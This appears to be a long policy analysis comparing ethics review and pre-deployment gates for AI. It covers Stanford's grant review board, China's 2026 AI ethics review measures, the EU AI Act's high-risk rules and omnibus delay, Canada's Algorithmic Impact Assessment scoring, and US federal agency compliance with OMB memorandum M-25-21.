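The ethics gate delayed the SPICE test but did not stop it, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of a gate stopping a dangerous technology. The panel did not recommend refusal, the councils did not refuse, and the team cancelled the test itself. The patent dispute surfaced during the delay but outside the gate's review, because none of the five criteria covered financial interests. The delay still mattered a good deal, because without it the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, about seven months before the cancellation.

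### Stanford's review of grant proposals

An ordinary research ethics board in the United States would have said little about where SPICE might lead. Institutional review boards protect the people whom researchers study, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that many boards therefore decline to review AI research without human subjects. They set up Stanford's Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the risks these boards leave out, which are risks to society, to groups within it and to the world.

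For the review, researchers applying to the university's AI institute attach a short statement to their grant proposal. It describes the most serious risks, the principles the team will use to reduce them, and how the research design applies those principles. For example, a team building an AI system to keep students enrolled might realise that the system could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to retain. The team could then bring in a specialist on marginalised learners and test whether the system works across groups.

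The institute first judges the proposals on merit. Those it wants to fund then go to a panel of Stanford faculty, whose fields have ranged from anthropology and philosophy to medicine and computer science. The panel can approve a proposal, return it with comments, ask for a conversation or, rarely, reject it. Several rounds may follow. The panel then sends its recommendation to the institute, which releases the money. It looks at each project again every year as part of the annual grant report.

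The panel gets much of its influence from its timing, because the researchers are close to getting the money but haven't yet fixed their data, partners or methods. This timing also saves the panel from reviewing proposals that would have failed anyway. However, the panel controls only this one source of money, so a team with another funder can carry on without its approval.

In its first year the board reviewed 41 proposals. All the large ones, and 29% of the smaller seed grants, went through at least one round of feedback. Bernstein and colleagues coded the panel's comments on 35 seed grants and found that the most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in the research, dual use (harmful as well as beneficial applications) and who was represented in the data. They also surveyed and interviewed researchers. Of those who responded, 58% felt the review had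 influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

These answers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the review reduces harm. The respondents had an interest in staying on good terms with a funder, although the team used interviewers from outside the board and the funding programme, which should have made criticism easier. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph to a new research question, and researchers can be grateful for advice that made no difference to anyone affected by their work. The study also had no comparison group of projects that skipped review.

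If the six proposals outside the 35 seed grants were the large ones, about 16 of the 41 proposals (39%) went back and forth with the panel. That is well below the 58% of researchers who reported an influence. The comparison is rough because one figure counts proposals and the other counts people, but it fits the idea that writing the statement changes some projects before any panelist reads it.

A better study would have independent raters compare research plans from before and after review, without knowing which was which. It would also check years later whether the teams had kept their promises.

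By November 2024 the board had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, and worked with more than 250 researchers. These figures come from a Stanford HAI (2024) letter urging the US National Science Foundation to build similar questions into its grant review. The panel had raised bias in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and privacy in 45%. These percentages show how often panelists raised each concern, but not how often the concern was justified. The letter does not report how many proposals the board rejected or how many mitigations were carried out. The board's founders co-signed the letter and co-wrote the first-year study.

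### China's AI ethics committees

China has gone much further than a single funder could. Ten government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued trial measures on AI ethics review in a notice dated 20 March 2026, which is reprinted in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) carried the official announcement on 3 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides a complete but unofficial English translation.

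The AI measures build on general rules for science and technology from 2023, which still govern anything the newer measures leave out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated the 2023 rules as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

The approval requirement covers AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The person in charge must apply to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside "service center" if it has no suitable committee. The provision on setting up committees refers back to the 2023 rules, which require an AI organisation to have one only if its research touches on sensitive areas of ethics. Geopolitechs overstates this in its commentary, describing committees as compulsory for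 every company and university that develops AI.

The application has three main parts. The first is the project plan, including the funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products and intended users. The second is an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies. The third is a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The committee then judges the project under six headings:

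- Human well-being: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its risks are reasonable for its benefits.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
- Control: whether the system can cope with extreme conditions, and whether users can guide it and intervene.
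- Transparency: whether the team reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks.
- Accountability: whether logs make each stage traceable, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team protects personal data sufficiently.

Nearly every heading depends on a word such as "reasonable" or "sufficient" without setting a threshold, so two committees could read the same file and disagree without either misapplying the measures. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) reports a similar complaint by the economist Jiang Xiaojuan at the founding conference of China's first national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026. Jiang said that ethical positions have principles but no concrete yardsticks, which makes them hard to apply.

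The committee chooses a procedure based on the project's risk and urgency. Some projects then need a second review by experts from outside the organisation.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The default | At least five members, drawn from different fields | 30 days from acceptance of the application |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, minor changes to an approved plan, or routine follow-up | At least two members named by the chair | 30 days |
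| Emergency | Public emergencies and similar situations | The committee, with outside advisers if needed | 72 hours in general, or 36 for the first review of a project that needs expert re-examination |
| Expert re-examination | Three listed activities, after the first review | A panel organised by a local or national authority | 30 days from the application |

Under the 2023 rules, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present. With the minimum of five present, four must agree, so it takes two members to block an approval. Under the simplified procedure, two reviewers can approve a project but cannot refuse it, because any negative opinion, doubt or disagreement sends the case to the general procedure. This saves time on harmless cases, provided the committee has identified them correctly.

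A committee can approve a project, refuse it or require changes, but sources differ on what happens after the changes. Geopolitechs translates the third option as "approval after modification", which would be a conditional approval. The ministry's own explanation, 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes it as "revise and review again", so the team must return to the committee. The ministry's wording is the better guide, and it makes the gate stricter.

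Applicants who disagree with a decision have three working days to appeal, and the committee must issue a new decision within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. The same committee decides the appeal, so the appeal is not an independent review. It also doesn't help people who would be harmed by a mistaken approval. They can report a violation, but a committee can approve a harmful project without breaking any rule.

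Approval lasts only as long as the risks stay much the same. The project leader must report changes in risk, and the committee must generally review the work again at least every 12 months, or every six months for the listed activities. The committee can suspend or end the work. These rules go further than Unilever's promise to monitor its models.

### The second review and its exemption

The measures list three activities that require expert re-examination:

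- developing systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- developing models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

After the organisation's committee has approved such a project, the organisation applies to a local authority or, if it is a centrally owned enterprise or central body, to the relevant national department. The authority then forms a panel, which under the 2023 rules must include at least five senior experts in the technical field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law, and nobody from the organisation's committee. The panel considers whether the committee's decision was lawful and reasonable. At least two-thirds of all panel members must approve, so an absence has the same effect as a vote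 against. The committee formally makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion, but the 2023 rules make it a violation to carry out a listed activity that has not passed re-examination.

Article 26 may remove much of this second check. Activities that already need registration, filing or approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI are exempt from re-examination if that regulation covers ethics. The industry ministry's science department, 工业和信息化部科技司, presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

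The exemption avoids duplication, but it could apply to the systems with the widest reach. Those most able to influence public opinion include recommendation feeds and public chatbots, which the other rules are meant to cover. Whether the exemption weakens protection depends on how carefully the other regulator examines ethics. A registration that only records a statement of compliance would be a poor substitute for review by a panel of experts.

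### What changed from the draft, and who enforces it

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft that the government published for comment in August 2025. CSET was still translating the final version in May 2026. The three listed activities and the Article 26 exemption are in both versions, but several other points changed.

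| Point | Draft, August 2025 | Final measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Five headings, none of them for privacy | Six, with separate headings for privacy and human well-being |
| Risk assessment | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from the expected application, plus monitoring and early warning |
| Service centers | No bar on reviewing and re-examining the same project | A center may not do both |
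| Penalties | Names the law on scientific and technological progress | Also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The privacy heading is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2023 rules already required committees to look at personal data. Barring a center from doing both reviews is an improvement, since it would otherwise be checking its own work. The change to the risk assessment is a step backward, if the translations are close to the Chinese. Many of the worst risks come from people using a tool in ways its makers didn't intend, and Stanford's panel raised that concern in three projects out of five. A committee can still ask about misuse, but an applicant could leave it out of the file and say that the measures required them to cover only the expected application.

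The measures set no fines of their own. Authorities must investigate violations and punish them under the four named laws and other rules, so the penalty depends on which law the conduct breaks. A company that skipped the review but handled its data lawfully would be harder to punish than one that also leaked personal information. The 2023 rules list offences such as forging an approval, starting work without one or going beyond its scope. They make the organisation mainly responsible for investigating itself, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its leaders are suspects.

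In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that already host national zones for AI development, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Its tasks included setting up committees and service centers, carrying out reviews and improving reporting. In August a vice minister, Xin Guobin, said the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, according to 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). Both reports come from the system's first eight months, and neither names a project that a committee refused or a company that was penalised. That is unsurprising for a new system, but it means nobody can yet say whether a large Chinese company would miss a launch date because of its ethics committee.

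Committees also need competent members. In August 2026 the medical ethicist Liu Junrong said that review committees' competence varies widely between institutions, and that a committee without the right expert should at least hire an independent adviser (张, 2026, *AI与伦理*). Liu was discussing medical research, where review committees are long established. Committees for AI are newer and will probably vary at least as much.

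### Coaching and veto

Stanford's board describes its work as coaching. Panelists comment on the team's safeguards, ask for details and point out risks the team missed. Stanford HAI describes a project to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. The researchers saw from examples in the statement template that someone could use the same tool to develop poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting policymakers, industry and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the board for help. Their request led the board to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

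Refusing approval would have stopped one tool but taught the researchers less than coaching did. Coaching works well when the team has good intentions and someone can find a workable fix. It doesn't help when the project's purpose is the problem, or when the team accepts the advice but changes nothing. In those cases, Stanford's panel explains to the researchers why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits and informs the funder, which decides whether to veto the project.

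The threat of refusal also gets more researchers to take part in the coaching. Bernstein and colleagues argue that voluntary checklists and drop-in sessions reach mainly the researchers who already care about ethics. Withholding the grant brings in everyone else. The SPICE panel similarly combined coaching with the threat of refusal, telling the team what was missing while the councils withheld the money.

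Panelists who coach a team may become attached to its project, and one who spent two months improving the team's safeguards will find it hard to declare them inadequate. China's measures address only part of this problem. A service center may not both review and re-examine a project, but nothing in the same article stops it from selling a company advice on a project and then reviewing that project. A simple remedy is to have one group advise and another decide, but that costs more, and a small university may not have enough qualified people for both.

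A board with limited resources should coach many teams and keep its formal veto for a short list of serious cases. Teams will start hiding problems if the board uses its veto every week. But if it has never used the veto after hundreds of cases, outsiders can't tell whether it really has one.

### How independent the boards are

An internal board knows the work and can see confidential data, but its members depend on the organisation whose projects they judge. China's rules are meant to offset this dependence. A committee must have at least seven members, including some from other organisations, and the organisation must give it staff, money and the freedom to work independently. However, the rules set no minimum share of outsiders, and the quorum rule in the AI measures focuses on fields of expertise, so it is unclear whether an outsider must be present. Members can serve repeated terms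 of up to five years, which gives those who want another term a reason not to raise objections.

Stanford's panelists come from outside the project but work at the same university. They may sit on other committees with the people they review, and they share an interest in Stanford winning grants and publishing good work. But their jobs are secure and don't depend on the AI institute, so a tenured philosopher can probably refuse approval more easily than a company lawyer can.

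Outside members do not help much if the company can ignore their advice. Axon, the US company that makes Tasers, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2022 the board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but the company soon announced plans to develop them for use against school shooters. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

Boards that depend on fees have a different weakness, because a client who dislikes a refusal can take the next project elsewhere. In an undercover test in the United States, a commercial review board approved a fictitious study. China's service centers face similar pressure, since other organisations commission them. Partners in a joint project may accept one another's reviews, so they might avoid a strict board by choosing the most lenient committee among them. Liu warned, in the same remarks on medical research, that mutual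 recognition does not mean going without review.

China's expert panels are independent of the company but not of the government. The industry ministry that leads on AI ethics also promotes the AI industry, and the pilot programme began in regions chosen for AI development. Under the 2023 rules, panels are to consider the state of China's scientific and technological development, which could favour a strategically important project. The government also has an interest in systems that influence public opinion, so a panel may be much less strict about a system the state wants to use than about threats to public order.

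The most important protections therefore limit how much control a project's supporters have over the board. Someone other than the sponsor should appoint the members and set their pay, members should serve long, non-renewable terms, and nobody who wants the project should be able to overrule a refusal privately. An organisation can keep an internal board for most cases if it sends the serious ones to people it did not choose. China's two-stage review has that structure, which is why the Article 26 exemption is so important.

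### Boards that build precedent

Boards often reach different decisions on the same case, and none of the three systems described here has a firm rule requiring them to treat like cases alike. China's pilot programme includes turning review experience into technical standards, which may help over time. Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas want to go further and make past decisions the basis of regulation. Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026) outlines their proposal.

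They argue that lawmakers cannot list in advance everything that AI may be able to do or every risk it may bring. Medical research had the same difficulty in the twentieth century and responded by having expert boards apply general principles case by case. They argue that this system later coped with technologies its designers could not have foreseen, such as CRISPR gene editing. They would keep the EU AI Act's tiers of risk, but expert boards, rather than the law itself, would decide which tier an AI system belongs in, and those decisions would guide later ones.

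The proposal would also extend a board's protection to more people. The Belmont principles were written for human subjects, but an AI system can harm people who never took part in any research. The proposal therefore covers direct users, third parties on whom a system acts and whole populations affected by its widespread use. With a hiring tool, for example, the recruiter is the user, the applicant is the third party and the population could be everyone looking for work in that industry. This extension is sensible and close to what Stanford's board already does. It leaves open who would speak for a population, since millions of job seekers cannot each give informed consent.

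The strongest objection is that precedent needs institutions that ethics boards don't have. Courts publish their reasons, lower courts have to follow higher ones, and appeal courts can settle conflicting rulings. Research ethics boards usually deliberate in private and don't have to follow one another's decisions. If one board put a hiring tool in the high-risk tier and another did not, a vendor would go to the lenient board and cite its decision as precedent. Developers would also lose the main advantage of a written list, which is that they can often tell what the law requires before they build anything.

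Precedent could make the Collingridge dilemma worse, too. The first board to see a new kind of system knows the least about it, yet its decision would influence all later decisions. A later board can depart from a bad precedent, as courts do, but by then other companies may have built products that rely on it.

Supporters can fairly reply that written lists also go out of date and that legislation is slow to change. They could also give boards the missing parts, which are published decisions, a duty to follow them and a body to hear appeals. Boards with all of these would amount to a regulator with its own case law. That might be a good regulator, but it would have little of the flexibility that made boards attractive.

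The CRISPR example also shows a weakness in ethics review. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics review documents. The boards' principles covered the new technology well enough, but nobody checked whether a board had really approved the work.

A more modest version of the proposal would avoid most of these problems. Legislators would keep control of the list of high-risk uses, since which harms deserve the strictest control is partly a political question. Boards would rule on borderline systems and publish their reasons, and a single appeal body would resolve conflicts. Rulings would expire after a few years unless someone renewed them, so that early guesses did not become permanent.

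## Checks before sale or government use

Research boards review plans, while product laws and government rules require checks later, when a company wants to sell a finished system or a department wants to start using one. Under the EU's AI Act, Canada's rules for automated decisions and the US rules for federal agencies, the first step is to sort systems by risk, and the riskier ones face the strictest requirements. The organisation that wants to go ahead usually does the sorting, so a system's supporters have a large say in whether it faces a serious check.

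### The EU's gate for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component (or the whole product) and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product, as it does for many medical devices. A separate list covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

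In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital laws. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The high-risk rules would therefore normally cover software that keeps a lift's doors shut between floors, but not software that shortens the wait for the lift.

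A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can also argue that its system is harmless even though the use is listed. Under the Act, the system can be exempt if, for example, it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so a tool that scores job applicants on their work histories stays high-risk. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it before sale and registers the system in an EU database. The omnibus removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the registration form. Regulators can still demand the full reasoning, but everyone else will see only which exemption the provider used.

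Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must compile technical documentation. This file must show that the provider manages risks throughout the system's life, uses suitable data, keeps logs, gives users clear instructions, allows for human oversight, and has made the system accurate, robust and secure. Small companies may use a simplified form of the documentation, which outside assessors must accept. The provider also needs a quality management system.

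Most of these requirements are general. For instance, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for a hiring tool. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request, are meant to provide the detail. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply.

The provider then assesses the system against the requirements, or has a notified body do it. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

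| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires; a manufacturer may do it alone only if that law allows this and it has applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements |

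Most of the uses people worry about are in the top row, so a company can put a hiring or credit tool on sale without outside approval. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in a database. Policing and migration systems go into a part of the database that the public can't see. If the declaration is wrong, regulators can fine the provider and order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The Act also has something close to a waiver, under which a national authority may let a particular system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

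A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a vendor that retrains its hiring tool every quarter does not need a new assessment if the original file described the retraining and its limits, but it does need one if it starts selling the tool to decide who gets dismissed. This is a better trigger for a new review than a fixed schedule, but the provider decides whether a change is substantial, and a company that updates its software every week will have many chances to call a change minor.

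### What applies in December 2026

None of this gate binds anyone yet. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to start.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the worst uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
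| High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The new bans, which took effect this month, cover a general image generator only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Applying them therefore still requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

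Systems already on the market get a further concession. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that model indefinitely without an assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The concession gives vendors a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and then to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer. However, it would be harsh to make companies recall products that were legal when they sold them.

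The European Union said late standards were a main reason for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. As of July 2026, lawmakers were still telling the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time". The rules will start on fixed dates even if the standards are late again. If they are, providers of hiring tools would have to assess themselves against the Act's general wording, and providers of biometric systems would lose the option of self-assessment unless the Commission had issued its own specifications.

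The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are also still in draft, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

To avoid a shortage of assessors, the omnibus lets notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices also assess the AI inside them. An authority must already have verified certain aspects of the bodies' competence and independence. The bodies must also apply for full approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin.

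### The rights assessment that some users must make

A conformity assessment covers a product that hundreds of customers may buy, and the provider cannot know how each will use it. The AI Act therefore requires some users to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public employer that uses a hiring tool must carry out the assessment, but a private employer using the same tool does not have to.

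Before first use, the organisation describes where the system fits into its work, how long and how often it will run, whom it will affect and how it could harm them. It also sets out who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the national regulator.

The regulator doesn't have to approve the assessment before the system goes live. An organisation that finds a serious risk, describes it accurately and sets up a complaints procedure has met this duty. The rights assessment is therefore required, but it isn't a gate, though a regulator that reads the results could use other powers to intervene. This duty is also postponed until 2 December 2027. The omnibus allows organisations to reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. That saves work, but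 a data protection assessment may reveal little about whether, for instance, a benefits system wrongly rejects disabled applicants.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada already requires federal departments that fully or partly automate administrative decisions to complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This scored online questionnaire comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management policy for the government. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77. Questions about data and about the impact on people carry the most weight, with maximums of 55 and 52 points.

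The answers to the risk questions add up to the raw score. Mitigation earns credit only if it reaches 80% of its maximum:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of 77, the current score equals the raw score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of 77 or more, the current score is 0.85 × the raw score.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The level determines what the department must do under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the policy behind the tool. The table lists the requirements that matter most for a gate.

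| Level | Score | Peer review before launch | Final decision in each case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert, or a published technical paper | The system may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | As for Level II | A person decides | The department's deputy head |
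| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, or a published technical paper | A person decides | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Requirements for public notice, explanations, staff training and backup plans also become stricter at higher levels. At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the project's outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

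The requirements increase most between Levels II and III. Starting at Level III, a person must make each final decision and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Systems at lower levels can decide cases alone and need no special approval to operate.

Suppose a department wants to automate part of its work on benefit claims, and its answers give a raw score of 96, or 56.8% of the maximum of 169. This puts the project at Level III. If its mitigation score is 61, or 79.2% of the maximum, the project stays there. With one more mitigation point (80.5%), the current score falls to 0.85 × 96 = 81.6, or 48.3%, and the project drops to Level II, where it no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a human decision-maker.

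A steep step like this gives a team a strong reason to look for one more "yes" among the mitigation questions. Oddly, the credit also means that good safeguards reduce the number of safeguards the directive requires. That may be defensible as a reward for early effort, but the credit depends on answers about plans, consultations and documents, and a team can have all of these while its system still makes bad decisions.

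The team could reach the same result through the risk questions. It needs to lose 12 points, which would bring its raw score down to 84, or 49.7%. The maximum score for each of the 16 data questions averages about 3.4 points, so lower answers to four of them could be enough. The team wouldn't have to lie, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know the answer. That rule is prudent for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it is a mistake for risk questions, because a team that hasn't investigated its data gets a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found problems. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be a simple correction, and would put the burden of proof back on the project.

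Teams can also see the effect of each answer before they commit to it, because they can use the online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* as many times as they need. This helps honest teams find safer designs and others find the answers that produce a lower impact level.

Publication is the main protection against this. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. It must publish the final version and be ready to produce documents that support its answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a system that helps prioritise work on employment insurance claims. The system's raw score was 30 and its mitigation score 29, which put it at Level I with no peer review or public notice. Readers can use the published answers to judge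 whether that is right. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments to understand how algorithms affect decisions on his clients' cases. But few applicants have such a lawyer, and a published answer can still be wrong.

### The rules for US federal agencies

The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to put minimum safeguards on "high-impact" uses. It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

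A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain critical assets. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, federal hiring, identifying criminal suspects and determining eligibility for benefits. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must document the reasons and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time.

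Before a high-impact system goes live, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. If a vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can still query the model and examine the answers. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system's development reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the remaining risk. The other required practices are monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals for people affected by decisions, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

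A system passes the gate when an official signs off on it. An independent reviewer sends comments to that official, who may disagree with them. Vought encourages agencies to give the signing role to officials who answer for the results of the work the AI supports. This makes one person clearly accountable, but that person is also the one who most wants the system to run.

An agency can lawfully proceed without meeting the requirements in two ways. The first is to run a pilot that is limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. People must be able to opt out of the pilot where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The second is a waiver. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.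 The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report a new waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify each waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver, with reasons. This improves on the Biden administration's rules, which allowed waivers but did not explicitly require agencies to disclose them, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

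Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards. After that date, they had to stop using any high-impact system that lacked them. The rule is unusually strong because it applies to systems already in use, which the EU mostly exempts.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Federal agencies' 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and compared some of their answers with their published inventories. The table draws on FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

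| Agency | What it reported around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all the safeguards in place; it had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Details of the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, although its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
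| State | One high-impact use retired; no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use relabelled as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory yet |

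The rule had some effect. Veterans Affairs produced records for 90 systems, including tools that help doctors read breast exams, and withdrew four from use or returned them to an earlier stage. Some relabelling was reasonable, such as the Energy Department's, which covered versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that is seldom used to make decisions about people. But the Environmental Protection Agency still listed a noncompliant high-impact system as deployed, although the memorandum required it to stop using that system.

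Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact AI uses, published its updated AI inventory in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had deleted its listed safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", also without a reason, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The update also omitted that tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". The department raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

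ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens awaiting a decision were to abscond. If the deadline caused the retirement, this is the rule's most important result so far. But the department gave no reason, and ICE may have retired the tool because it was of little use.

Retiring a system protects the people it affected, but relabeling it can leave it running with fewer checks. Whether that is acceptable depends entirely on whether the new label is correct.

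Nobody has published a government-wide count of waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report them, but FedScoop found that most inventories do not mention any. It described one in use at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed neither the review nor the waiver.

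Agencies are more likely to have used so few waivers because they could reclassify uses than because the safeguards were easy to apply. Reclassification removes every requirement at once and doesn't need annual renewal. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not" in their 2025 inventories, about one for every four that they accepted as high-impact. Agencies must also publish reasons for these decisions, but Homeland Security did not always do so.

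### The meaning of "a principal basis"

Many of the 110 decisions relied on the argument that the AI was not a principal basis for anything. Homeland Security used this argument for ELITE, a Palantir tool that generates leads for immigration enforcement. FedScoop quotes the department as reasoning that the tool only outputs addresses in a standard format. But officers who receive an address may go there and arrest someone.

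M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026. OMB's later memorandum on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), separately covers contract terms. The interpretation of M-25-21 changed on 27 August, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is on the list of categories presumed to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, the decision has its own justification.

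A careful official with ten applications can review each one independently. An official with 800 will read the 30 that the software ranked highest, and the ranking will in effect be the decision for the other 770. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so human review alone should not settle whether a use is high-impact. The personnel office accepts this in principle, but it will be hard to check claims that a use meets its test, and such claims will be easy to make.

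Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, suggested to FedScoop that a simpler question would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be easier to answer and harder to avoid, but it would also cover many trivial uses, such as software that sorts applications by date. Agencies would need a quick way to clear those.

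### The three systems compared

| | EU AI Act | Canada | US federal agencies |
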